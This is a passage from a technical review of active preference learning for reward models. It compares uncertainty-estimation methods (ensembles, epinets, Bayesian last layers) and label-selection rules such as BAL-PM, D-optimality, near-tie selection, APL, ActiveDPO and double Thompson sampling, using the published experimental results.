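Dwaracherla and colleagues ran this check on reward models trained with 40,000 comparisons. Their ENN and a reward model with a single head had similar losses on single comparisons, but the ENN had a much lower joint loss. Randomly chosen comparisons are nearly independent, so distinguishing the models by joint loss would take a very large set of them. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore used dyadic sampling, which picks two comparisons at random, draws repeatedly from those two and averages the joint loss over many such sets.

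Repeating a comparison makes sense only if its outcome can vary between draws. Dwaracherla and colleagues could repeat comparisons because they could take the true preference probabilities from their simulated labeller. Most human datasets have a single verdict per pair, and repeating it would make every pair look settled, so a test with people would need several labels for some pairs. Dwaracherla and colleagues also chose the learning rate by the joint loss, which somewhat favours the ENN on that measure.

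### Comparisons of the methods in 2026

*RewardUQ* compared 20 small heads, eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 patterns and the Bayesian last layer. It tuned each method's settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons labeled by a language model. It also trained the methods on two other datasets, of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested all of them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The base models were the general-purpose Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, up to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. *RewardUQ* ran LoRA and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because these methods needed more computation.

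Each method gave every response a reward and an interval around it, and *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. For $T$ correct and $F$ wrong predictions, of which $CT$ and $CF$ are confident, its ranking score is

$$\frac{CT}{T+0.2F}-\frac{CF}{F+0.2T}.$$

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the small heads on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian layer and the small heads, which keep the base network frozen, did much better on the Skywork models than on plain Qwen3. On plain Qwen3 they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which also train the rest of the network. Most earlier work on reward models that express uncertainty started from a general-purpose model, and the researchers conclude that much of it could have done better with a model already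 tuned to predict preferences.

Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Most methods were reasonably well calibrated. Their predicted preference probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.10 on average, and their upper and lower bounds missed by less than 0.04. The exception was the set of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the error of the bounds rose sharply. The search over settings selected a penalty for moving away from the starting weights for most of the ten base models but no penalty for two of them, so the penalty does not always help by this measure.

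The ranking score depends on accuracy as well as uncertainty, so the finding about starting models is weaker evidence about disagreement. For example, a model that is right on 80 of 100 comparisons, and confident on 40 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones, scores 0.34. If its intervals had zero width, making it confident about everything, it would score 0.40. A model with zero-width intervals that is right on 70 of 100 would score 0.24. The Skywork models would therefore have some of their lead even if their uncertainty estimates were useless, because they are more accurate. *RewardUQ* partly guards against this by discarding poorly calibrated settings before ranking the rest.

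The intervals can also overstate uncertainty about a comparison, because they describe each response separately. In the two-feature example above, suppose the responses have features (1, 5) and (0, 5). The second feature is nearly untested, so each reward has a standard deviation of about 5. But the responses have the same value for that feature, so the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The intervals would overlap even though the labels leave little doubt about which response is better.

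*RewardUQ* did not test the methods by using them to choose which comparisons to label. It also did not include ensembles of separately pretrained models or bootstrapped copies, so it doesn't measure what a developer loses by choosing a method that needs less compute.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, included deep ensembles and dropout among the baselines for a method of their own, which predicts a range for each reward. All the methods started from the same Llama 3 reward model and learned to predict ratings of single responses. The researchers ranked the test responses by estimated uncertainty and measured the prediction error on the less uncertain half. This table gives the mean squared error on three datasets, where lower is better:

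| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.476 | 0.491 | 0.103 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Both the deep ensemble and dropout identified the more reliable predictions far better than chance. The deep ensemble was clearly better than dropout on UltraFeedback, about the same on HelpSteer and worse on PKU-SafeRLHF. A packed ensemble, which fits several small networks into the space of one, did slightly worse than the deep ensemble on two datasets by squared error. It did better on all three by the share of variation explained, but that measure also depends on how varied the ratings in the selected half are, so squared error is the more reliable measure.

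The advantage of Pan and colleagues' own method doesn't extend to choosing which comparisons to label, because its ranges are also wide where people disagree, however much data there is. The ranges are useful for the method's original purpose, which was deciding which rewards to trust.

### What heads on one shared network can and cannot express

Small heads and the Bayesian last layer need the least compute, but they can't express uncertainty about differences that their shared features miss. Two responses with identical features get identical scores from every head, even with added layers or fixed random networks that read those features. For the Bayesian layer, the standard deviation of the gap between two responses' scores is at most the length of their feature difference, $\Delta\phi$, divided by $\sqrt\lambda$.

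A random network that takes the raw text as input instead of the features could distinguish two responses with identical features. But if the trainable part still took only the features as input, it could never learn to cancel the difference, and the heads would keep disagreeing about the pair no matter how many people labelled it.

Disagreement among heads can reflect uncertainty about how features translate into preferences. A pretrained network may clearly represent that one answer is formal and cites sources while the other is short and friendly, but contain no information about which one labellers prefer. Heads with different starting weights will disagree about this until they are trained on labels that settle it. Where a good base model already represents the qualities people care about, the mapping from features to preferences may be most of what a reward model has to learn.

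Heads that share a network cannot disagree about two responses with identical features. How much this matters for label selection depends on what the labels will train. If only the heads learn, a label on such a pair teaches them nothing, so a selection rule can safely skip it. If the developer fine-tunes the whole reward model, that label could teach the network to represent the difference between the responses. It may then be one of the most valuable in the pool, but disagreement among the heads will not select it. Dwaracherla and colleagues, whose heads did select useful comparisons, note that training the shared network as well would improve performance, but they leave how to explore in that setting to later work.

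Shared features can also make unfamiliar text look familiar. A network may give a legal answer with invented citations nearly the same features as one with real citations. If labellers have often preferred answers that look well sourced, the heads will all give the invented citations similar high scores, and the Bayesian layer will produce low uncertainty because many labelled pairs differ along that direction in feature space. Adapters can distinguish the two answers only if training changes the features enough.

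There is some direct evidence that a single pretrained network can support useful selection. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) added an epinet to the early language model BERT and fine-tuned it on standard language-understanding tasks. At each training step, they drew a large batch of unlabelled examples and selected the most uncertain for labelling. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, this matched the accuracy of training on the full set with about half the labels. Unlike Gleave and Irving, Osband and colleagues found that ensembles and dropout also helped, although these needed more computation than the epinet for the same result.

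That experiment used correct-class labels, which are less noisy than preference labels, so the result is weaker evidence about preference data than about the shared network. It is still some evidence that ensemble members built on one pretrained model can disagree usefully.

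## Choosing comparisons from an existing pool without redundancy

Even with good uncertainty estimates for each comparison, picking the highest-scoring ones can produce a poor batch, because they are often near-copies of one another.

### Why the most uncertain pairs make a poor batch

Suppose half of an ensemble gives response A a 0.9 probability of being preferred, and the other half gives it 0.1. The comparison's mutual information, which is how much one label should reveal about which models are right, is 0.53 bits. If the pool holds ten near-copies of this comparison, each scores 0.53, so a rule that picks the highest scores sends all ten to labellers, for an apparent total of 5.3 bits. Together, the labels can provide at most 1 bit, because they all bear on the same question of which half of the ensemble is right. The first label should provide 0.53 bits, the second 0.21, the third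 0.12, and the other seven 0.14 combined.

The waste is greater when labels are more reliable. If the two halves had predicted 0.99 and 0.01, the first label would supply 0.92 bits and the second only 0.06.

Retraining after every label would solve the problem, because the first answer would bring the members closer to agreement and the other nine copies would lose their high scores. With batches of 320, this would take 320 rounds of training per batch. Another solution is to score the batch as a whole, as the BatchBALD method does. The exact calculation grows combinatorially, since a batch of 320 comparisons has 2³²⁰ possible sets of answers. Even greedy approximations take a lot of computation, so Melo and colleagues consider this approach impractical for language-model preference data.

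A small ensemble would also distort the joint score. Four members can represent at most 2 bits of uncertainty about which of them is right, so after a few labels every further comparison would score as redundant, even one on an unrelated subject.

### BAL-PM and the spread of prompts

Melo and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier attempts, such as Gleave and Irving's, to redundancy and poor uncertainty estimates. Redundancy was probably a smaller factor in that case than it is when a rule takes the top-scoring pairs from the whole pool. Gleave and Irving's rule considered only 16 randomly drawn pairs for each label, which limits how many near-copies can enter a batch.

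Melo and colleagues' Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM) keeps mutual information and adds a score that spreads the batch over different prompts. Its ensemble consists of small networks, with hidden layers of 2,048 and 256 units, that read last-layer features from a frozen language model. The language model has to process each text only once. After that, an experiment takes about a day on one GPU, even with a base model of 140 billion parameters.

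BAL-PM picks the comparison with the highest value of

$$\hat U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\Big[\log D(x)-\tfrac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat U$ is the mutual information. The bracket estimates how much the prompt $x$ would add to the entropy, or spread, of the prompts selected so far. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from $x$ to its 13th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ counts the selected prompts that are closer to $x$ than that neighbour. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. Melo and colleagues tuned the constants to $d=1$ and $\beta=0.01$.

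With these settings, the first selected prompt near $x$ lowers the score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. Suppose ten comparisons about one Reddit post each have a mutual information of 0.050, and a comparison about a dissimilar but equally unusual post has 0.045. BAL-PM picks one of the ten first. The scores of the other nine then drop by 0.01, so it picks the comparison about the other post next. The learner can update $n(x)$ after every pick because this needs no label, but it recalculates the mutual information only after the batch has been labeled and the ensemble retrained.

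Melo and colleagues used the same human comparisons of summaries as Gleave and Irving, with the Reddit training set as the pool. They ran each method with five random seeds. Each run started with labels for 320 randomly chosen comparisons and added 320 more in each of 75 rounds. They tested the models on 50,719 other Reddit comparisons and on comparisons of news summaries, which the pool did not include. They scored the models by average log-likelihood, which depends on how well a model predicts both which response people prefer and how strongly they prefer it.

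BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on the Reddit test set and 68% fewer on the news summaries. Plain selection by mutual information (BALD) did no better than random choice on Reddit, as in Gleave and Irving's experiment, but beat it on news. BAL-PM also beat three rules that add randomness to the BALD scores to reduce redundancy.

The duplicates in BALD's batches fit this explanation. The pool had only about 14,000 distinct posts, so each appeared in six or seven comparisons on average. Only about 70% of the posts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, while almost every BAL-PM batch had no repeated posts. BALD sometimes picked more than ten comparisons about a single post. In the part of its first batch that Melo and colleagues print, fewer than 20 posts account for almost 50 comparisons.

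With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still reduced the number of labels needed on Reddit by 31% to 33%, and BALD still gave no improvement. So a weak base model doesn't explain BALD's failure in these experiments. The members of BAL-PM's ensemble share all their features, more than the members of Gleave and Irving's ensemble did, yet their disagreement was useful once the batches were diverse.

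Performance fell when Melo and colleagues removed either the prompt score or mutual information from the formula. It also fell sharply when they replaced mutual information with predictive entropy, which favours pairs that people disagree about. Adding the prompt score improved results with other uncertainty estimates too, including dropout, so redundancy is not limited to ensembles.

BAL-PM needed 24,000 labels to match a model trained on the full set of 92,858 comparisons. Much of this 74% reduction probably comes from the small networks improving little after a few tens of thousands of labels. If the label efficiency of 1.5 holds at 24,000 labels, labeling about 36,000 randomly chosen comparisons would have done as well.

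Melo and colleagues also used a separate set of 33,083 labelled comparisons, which a real project would not have, to decide when to stop training and which constants to use. Every method had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but a developer trying to save labels would have to tune BAL-PM with far fewer. BAL-PM still worked well when $\beta$ was ten times too high or too low.

They did not tune a language model with their reward models. Their evidence that a better log-likelihood produces a better policy comes from a toy problem in which prompts and responses are single numbers. They also warn that the prompt score can favour nonsensical prompts if these are far apart in the feature space. A pool of real user messages would be a harder test of this because it contains more junk than a curated set of Reddit posts.

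### Fisher information in place of an ensemble

The Bayesian last layer needs no ensemble, because a formula gives the uncertainty about the final weights $w$. Each labelled comparison contributes its Fisher information to that formula, and this quantity follows from the log-likelihood of the label. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference between the two responses' features, $p$ the predicted probability that the first response wins, and $c$ the label, which is 1 if it does win and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood is

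$$\ell = c\ln p+(1-c)\ln(1-p).$$

Its derivative with respect to $w$ is $(c-p)\,\Delta\phi$. Fisher information is the average of this derivative multiplied by its own transpose:

$$\mathcal I=\mathbb E\big[(c-p)^2\big]\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top=p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top .$$

The last step holds because $c$ is 1 with probability $p$, so the average of $(c-p)^2$ is $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)$. This doesn't depend on the label, so the learner can calculate the expected information before anyone labels the comparison.

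Both factors count, so the most informative comparison is a near-tie between dissimilar responses. Suppose there are two features and the current weights are 2 and 0:

| Comparison | Feature difference | Predicted probability | $p(1-p)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical responses | (0.1, 0) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Clear winner | (2, 0) | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.07 |
| Tie between dissimilar responses | (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

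The near-identical responses are almost tied, but labeling them provides very little information. Even when responses differ only in the first feature, the closest pairs are not the most informative. Information peaks at only 0.11, at a difference of 1.2, where the predicted probability is 0.92. Labeling a tied pair is most informative when the responses differ in ways the reward model has not yet learned to score.

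*Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies this idea to the last layer of a neural reward model. It uses D-optimality, a criterion from classical experimental design, to choose the batch that maximises the determinant of the summed information matrix. Maximising this determinant is equivalent to minimising the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie.

The determinant accounts for redundancy. Suppose two weights each start with 1 unit of information, so the determinant is 1. Ten comparisons that each add 1 unit about the same weight raise the determinant to 11, while five comparisons about each weight raise it to 6 × 6, or 36.

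D-optimality is also closely related to mutual information. Adding a comparison multiplies the determinant by $1+p(1-p)u^2$, where $u$ is the standard deviation of the score gap under a Bayesian last layer. When $p(1-p)u^2$ is small, half the base-2 logarithm of that factor is about $0.72\,p(1-p)u^2$, which is also the approximation for mutual information when the models are similar. For a single label, D-optimality and BALD therefore rank comparisons nearly the same, but D-optimality needs only one network.

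Finding the best batch would still mean searching an enormous number of subsets. Shen and colleagues instead give every candidate a weight of 1, calculate how quickly the determinant changes with each weight, and take the candidates with the largest effect. For candidate $i$, the effect is proportional to

$$p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i^\top F^{-1}\Delta\phi_i,$$

where $F$ is the information matrix of all the candidates together. If ten identical comparisons are the only ones that reveal anything about some weight, each scores 0.1, while a comparison that is alone in its direction scores 1. This pushes common near-copies down the ranking. It does not remove redundancy completely, because the scores stay fixed while the learner fills the batch, so two copies of a rare comparison score 0.5 each and can both get in.

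Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules using features from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The reward model was a network with three hidden layers, and other reward models simulated the labellers. The prompts came from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, with ten responses each. In every round, the learner received the pairs from 500 random prompts and had between 125 and 1,000 of those pairs labelled. Shen and colleagues then measured how well each reward model ranked 500 new responses per prompt and how good its top choice was.

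D-optimality and a variant that also counts the information in earlier labels led to better rankings of responses than the other rules, including BatchBALD, which scores the batch jointly. Their results also varied less across five runs. Shen and colleagues suggest that their method was more robust than a fully Bayesian network because it fits the earlier layers in the ordinary way, while the fully Bayesian network's performance depends on more assumptions. Smaller batches also improved D-optimality's results, and retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes. This supports frequent retraining in principle, but people can't return 125 labels every few minutes unless many work at once.

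### Comparisons across different prompts

A comparison usually shows two responses to the same prompt. Shen and colleagues also tried pairing responses to different prompts, with the labeller judging which response better answered its own prompt. This increased the number of possible comparisons in a round from 22,500 to roughly 25 million, from which they drew 20,000 candidates. Learning was generally faster with these comparisons under every selection rule. The rule that picks comparisons with predictions closest to 0.5 improved the most, but the two versions of D-optimality still performed best.

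One reason is that Fisher information is higher for comparisons between dissimilar responses with similar scores. Two responses to the same prompt share its subject, so their features often differ in only a few directions, while responses to different prompts can differ in almost any direction. A larger set of candidates is also more likely to contain such pairs.

However, the simulated labeller may make comparisons across prompts look easier than they are. A reward model gives every response a number, so it can compare an answer about tax law with a poem as easily as it compares two poems. A person may find the first comparison slow to make or meaningless. The reward model's judgement may also be arbitrary, because reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. The result is a good reason to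 test cross-prompt comparisons with people, but it does not yet show that they save human labels.

### Optimal design and the near-tie rule

D-optimality is one of several criteria for deciding, before an experiment, which measurements to take. Another, G-optimality, minimises the largest uncertainty about any single prediction. Zhao and Jun describe several methods that apply such criteria to preference labels. Active Preference Optimization (APO) labels the comparison whose score gap is most uncertain under the current model. A method by Mukherjee and colleagues fixes the whole allocation of labels in advance, so it can't adapt to the answers, but it suits a project that receives all its labels at once.

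Zhao and Jun's near-tie rule also takes account of where the gap probably lies. It labels the comparison with the largest value of

$$D_t(z)-|\hat\theta_t\cdot z|,$$

where $z$ is the feature difference, $\hat\theta_t\cdot z$ is the estimated gap, and $D_t(z)$ is the half-width of its confidence interval. The result is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. Once the value is negative, the preferred response is clear and the rule moves on.

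The paper illustrates the gain with $d$ comparisons that share no features, so a label on one gives no information about the others. One comparison has a small gap $\epsilon$, and the rest have a gap of 1. G-optimal selection spreads its labels almost evenly, so every comparison gets as many as the hardest one needs, about $d/\epsilon^2$ in total. The near-tie rule needs about $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and $\epsilon=0.1$, the totals are 10,000 labels for G-optimal selection and 200 for the near-tie rule, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

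About half of those 200 labels go to the one pair that is almost a tie. A developer who only wanted to avoid large mistakes could stop both methods much earlier, and the difference between them would shrink.

Zhao and Jun also prove that a more elaborate version, which recalculates the best allocation of labels in rounds, needs close to the fewest labels possible for any method. Because the proof requires labels that do not depend on earlier answers, this version ends by labelling again all the comparisons it chose, which roughly doubles the number of labels.

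Zhao and Jun tested the simple near-tie rule by training a linear final layer on frozen features from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using human labels from Anthropic's dataset. They chose 50 comparisons at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. The near-tie rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out labels than random choice and four other rules. D-optimality did well early and then stalled, while choosing the smallest estimated gap started slowly but almost caught up.

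Each reward model also picked the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged the chosen responses, and on average the near-tie rule did better than every alternative. Its advantage over D-optimality was small, however, and some confidence intervals included zero.

A synthetic test shows how favoring ties can create redundancy. The pool had 60 easy comparisons and 40 hard ones. The hard ones all pointed in the same direction in feature space, apart from a small component that set their gaps. A rule that always chose the smallest estimated gap used most of its labels on the hard group. This gave a good estimate of that one direction but left many easy comparisons uncertain. Zhao and Jun's round-based method settled more comparisons than any alternative at about 10,000 labels and at 20,000.

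### Selecting with the policy itself

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so there is no ensemble whose disagreement can be measured. Methods for DPO instead choose among pairs the policy has just generated, using the policy's own outputs, including its implicit reward for each response.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, first keep the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy. From these, they choose the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, which is the opposite of choosing near-ties. They reason that a label produces a large update when it contradicts a confident prediction.

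Such contradictions are rare if the policy's confidence is justified. For a well-calibrated prediction $p$, the expected strength of the update is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for a tie, 0.18 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.02 at $p = 0.99$. Choosing the largest gaps can therefore help only while the policy is often confidently wrong. Muldrew and colleagues similarly say that their rule prioritises large updates early in fine-tuning.

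Active Preference Learning (APL) improved the win rate of the fine-tuned model by 1% to 6% on average in tests on models of about 1 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the labeller. GPT-4 was chosen because it gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time when asked twice about 50 pairs, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. Human labellers are much less consistent than GPT-4, so the gain may not carry over to them.

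*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later tested a version of APL on four newer models of up to 7 billion parameters, with reward models and GPT-5 models as labellers. This version had no consistent advantage over random choice in win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

APL did help in one case where training was unstable. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters lost an average of 9.55 points on general benchmarks when it trained on randomly chosen pairs, because some runs collapsed. With APL, its score barely changed. Oh and colleagues interpret this as protection against bad runs rather than a reduction in the number of labels needed.

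ActiveDPO, which Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, propose, measures uncertainty with the gradient of the implied reward, which records how each weight of the policy would change the score. Let $g$ be the difference between the gradients for two responses. The method labels the pair with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1}g},$$

where $V$ adds up $g\,g^\top$ over the pairs it has already selected. The score is high when a label would change the policy in a direction that earlier labels have not covered. $V$ grows after each pick without waiting for the label, so near-copies lose value while the batch is still filling. Unlike Fisher information, the formula has no factor $p(1-p)$, so it gives no preference to ties.

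The full gradient has as many entries as the policy has weights, so Lin and colleagues use only the gradient of a low-rank adapter and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. They also scale every gradient to the same norm, because response length otherwise affects the selection. Their paper gives contradictory explanations for this effect, one in which long responses have small gradients and one in which they have large ones. The scaling improved results on long answers to questions but made little difference on summaries, whose lengths vary less.

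In each round, the learner chose 50 of 3,000 newly generated pairs, and a reward model trained on human labels picked the better response in each. Across three language models and two tasks, ActiveDPO generally earned a higher average reward than random choice, APO and APL. APL did well in the first round with Llama 2 but later fell below random choice, as expected if confident mistakes become rarer with training. The comparison with APO is less fair because APO kept choosing from old responses while the other methods used responses from the updated policy. The same reward model graded the final responses, so the scores measure agreement with that model more directly than agreement with people.

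Lin and colleagues also found that the best data depends on the model. They fine-tuned one Gemma model on two sets of examples, then trained both versions on the same three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. A batch that suits the current policy may therefore be a poor choice for the next one.

In the following table, BAL-PM's gain is the percentage of labels saved, while the other gains are differences in performance after the same number of labels.

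| Method | Source of uncertainty | Labels | Compared with | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALD | Disagreement among small networks on frozen features | Human | Random choice | None on Reddit summaries, some on news summaries |
| BAL-PM | The same disagreement, plus the spread of prompts | Human | Random choice | 33% fewer labels on Reddit summaries, 68% fewer on news summaries |
| D-optimality on the last layer | Fisher information | Simulated by reward models | Other selection rules | Better ranking of responses |
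| Near-tie rule | Confidence width minus estimated gap | Human | Random choice and four other rules | Higher accuracy, with a small and uncertain lead over D-optimality in choosing responses |
| APL, original test | Policy entropy and gap in implied reward | GPT-4 | Random choice | Win rate 1% to 6% better on average |
| APL, 2026 test | Policy entropy and gap in implied reward | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Random choice | No consistent gain |
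| ActiveDPO | Gradient of the policy's implied reward | Simulated by a reward model | Random choice, APO and APL | Higher average reward in most settings |

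## Choosing which two generated responses to compare

A learner that generates its own candidate responses can choose the pair whose label would give the reward model the most information or the pair whose label would help most in finding the best response, and these are often different pairs.

### Learning the most or finding the best

Zhao and Jun argue against judging a reward model only by its top choice. If people rank three responses first, second and third, a reward model can pick the right winner and still fail to tell the second from the third. This matters when the policy cannot yet produce the best response, because training must then reward the second more than the third. However, a label that separates two responses helps little if the policy would never produce either.

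Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, add that the right choice depends on who does the labelling. They measure the cost of showing someone the responses $y$ and $y'$ as

$$R = r(x,y^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y) + r(x,y')\big),$$

where $y^*$ is the best response to the prompt. A chatbot that asks its users to choose between two answers has to keep this cost low, because the users want a good answer. Paid labellers can read bad responses without harm, so a developer who hires them cares only about how good the final policy is and how many labels it takes.

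### Four selection rules

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways of picking the two responses.

Passive sampling draws two responses from the language model, redrawing the second until it differs from the first. It uses no reward model.

Boltzmann exploration uses a reward model without uncertainty estimates. It generates $N$ responses, scores each one and draws two of them without replacement, with probabilities

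$$q_n = \frac{e^{r(x,y_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_m)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At a very high temperature, every response is equally likely, as in passive sampling. Near zero, the rule almost always picks the two responses with the highest scores.

Infomax applies the variance rule from Gleave and Irving's pool experiment to newly generated responses, using an epistemic neural network (ENN). It generates $N$ responses, draws $M$ values of the epistemic index, and selects the pair of responses whose preference probability varies most across those values.

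Double Thompson sampling also uses an ENN. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which Gleave and Irving also tried, follows one randomly drawn reward function, so it takes each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best. The double version works as follows:

1. Generate $N$ responses.
2. Draw one index value and take the response with the highest reward under it.
3. Draw another index value and take the response with the highest reward under that one.
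4. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 3, up to $K$ times.
5. If they are still the same, choose the second response at random.

Dwaracherla and colleagues set $K$ to 30. With ten heads, that is usually enough draws to find a second response even if only one head ranks a different response first. The chance that all 30 draws miss that head is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%.

### One prompt with four responses

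Suppose that an ensemble of four members scores four responses to a prompt:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2.5 |
| D | −4 | −4 | −1 | −1 | −2.5 |

All the members score A and B high and C and D low. They disagree by 1 point about whether A or B is better, and by 3 points about whether C or D is better.

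The next table shows how useful a label on each pair would be. The last column gives the average increase, after the label, in the expected score of the response that the ensemble would pick as best. It assumes that the ensemble members start with equal weight and that Bayes' rule updates the weights after the label.

| Pair | Probability that the first wins, by member | Variance | Mutual information (bits) | Gain in the picked response |
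|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.73, 0.27, 0.73, 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| C and D | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.98, 0.95, 0.999, 0.998 | 0.0004 | 0.015 | 0.01 |

The other three pairs of a good and a poor response give the same last three values as A and C. Dwaracherla and colleagues divide the variance by $M-1$ instead of $M$. This would change the first two variances to 0.07 and 0.27 but leave the order the same.

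Infomax selects C and D. If the labeler chose C, the combined weight of members 1 and 2 would rise from 50% to 95%. But one of those members prefers A and the other prefers B, so the ensemble's uncertainty about the best response would not change.

Double Thompson sampling selects A and B. Members 1 and 3 rank A first and members 2 and 4 rank B first, so each new draw has an even chance of differing from the first response. If the labeler prefers A, the combined weight of members 1 and 3 rises to 73%, and A's expected score rises from 2.5 to 2.73.

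The label on C and D still has some value, because each member is a reward function that applies to every prompt. If members 1 and 2 also disagree with members 3 and 4 on other prompts, learning which two are right would help on those prompts too. Infomax is therefore a reasonable rule when the reward model is highly uncertain on all kinds of prompts.

Passive sampling would choose A and B one time in six if the language model produced all four responses equally often. Boltzmann exploration using the average scores would choose them 98% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 28% at a temperature of 10. At a low temperature, it does as well as double Thompson sampling in this example.

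Boltzmann exploration can miss a response that only one member scores highly. Suppose the first three members score a fifth response, E, at 0 and the fourth scores it at 6, for an average of 1.5. At a temperature of 0.1, Boltzmann exploration would almost never select E, because E's average is 1 point below those of A and B. Double Thompson sampling would include E in 58% of its comparisons, because member 4 ranks it first. If member 4 is right, E is much better than the alternatives, but this can only be confirmed if humans label comparisons that include E.

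Double Thompson sampling ignores how informative a label would be. Liu and colleagues warn that it can keep comparing responses already known to be good while neglecting others that might be better. For paid labelling, they propose choosing the first response by Thompson sampling and the second by infomax, which picks the response whose comparison with the first has the largest variance. Without E, this rule also selects A and B. With E, it always includes E, because the variance is 0.16 for A and E but only 0.05 for A and B. In their tests of the rule, they kept updating the language model, which changes which comparisons are worth making.

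### The Gemini Nano experiment

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the four rules on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. In each round, the learner received 32 prompts, generated 100 responses to each with Gemini Nano, and sent one pair per prompt to the Gemini Pro simulator. Infomax and double Thompson sampling used the ENN with ten small heads, while passive sampling and Boltzmann exploration used a single head of the same size.

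To measure progress, they used 2,048 prompts the learner had not seen. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and they picked the one the reward model scored highest. The simulated labeller compared it with a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano. The win rate was the labeller's average probability of preferring the picked response. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

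Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax keeps collecting information whether or not it helps find good responses, as with C and D in the example. Passive sampling needed 30,000 labels to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many.

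Boltzmann exploration was the best rule that didn't use uncertainty estimates, and it worked best at low temperatures. Taking the top-scoring response first and drawing only the second at random did no better. Part of the gain over passive sampling therefore comes from comparing responses that already score well. Double Thompson sampling's large lead over Boltzmann exploration is better evidence that disagreement among the heads is useful.

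They illustrate the difference with one prompt and two responses, the first of which the simulated labeller prefers 57.5% of the time. Both learners at some point wrongly favoured the second response. The ENN's uncertainty interval always included the possibility that the first was better. After 40,000 labels, the learner using double Thompson sampling favoured the first response, while the Boltzmann learner still favoured the second. This is a single chosen prompt with nearly tied responses, so it shows how recovery can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

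The tenfold saving depends on the point on the learning curves where the comparison is made. All the curves flattened, and on a flat curve a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in labels. If the last 20,000 of 30,000 passive labels raised the win rate by only one point, a rule that was one point better throughout would appear to save two thirds of the labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues say the saving seemed to grow with the number of labels, although they call the plots inconclusive, and they speculate that it could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of labels. But the flattening suggests that small heads on a frozen network soon reach their limit, so the results don't support that extrapolation.

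The passive learner may also have been weaker than necessary, because each learner kept only its latest 3,200 labels for training. Double Thompson sampling had collected about 3,000 labels when it matched the passive learner, so it could still train on all of them. The passive learner had discarded almost nine tenths of its 30,000 labels by then, though its weights still reflected some of what it had learned from them. A conventional pipeline would train on all 30,000.

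The test also suits double Thompson sampling, because it measures only whether the reward model can find the best of 100 responses from Gemini Nano, and double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels on finding the best responses. Infomax might have done better on a test of accuracy over random pairs. Best-of-100 selection is still a sensible test if the developer wants a better policy.

Saving labels this way requires more computation. At 100 responses per label, 3,000 labels require 300,000 generated responses, whereas 30,000 passive labels require about 60,000. Generating 240,000 extra responses to save 27,000 human judgements is probably worthwhile for most projects.

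The language model itself never changed in this experiment. Asghari and colleagues, who update theirs as labels arrive, use a rule that seeks information.

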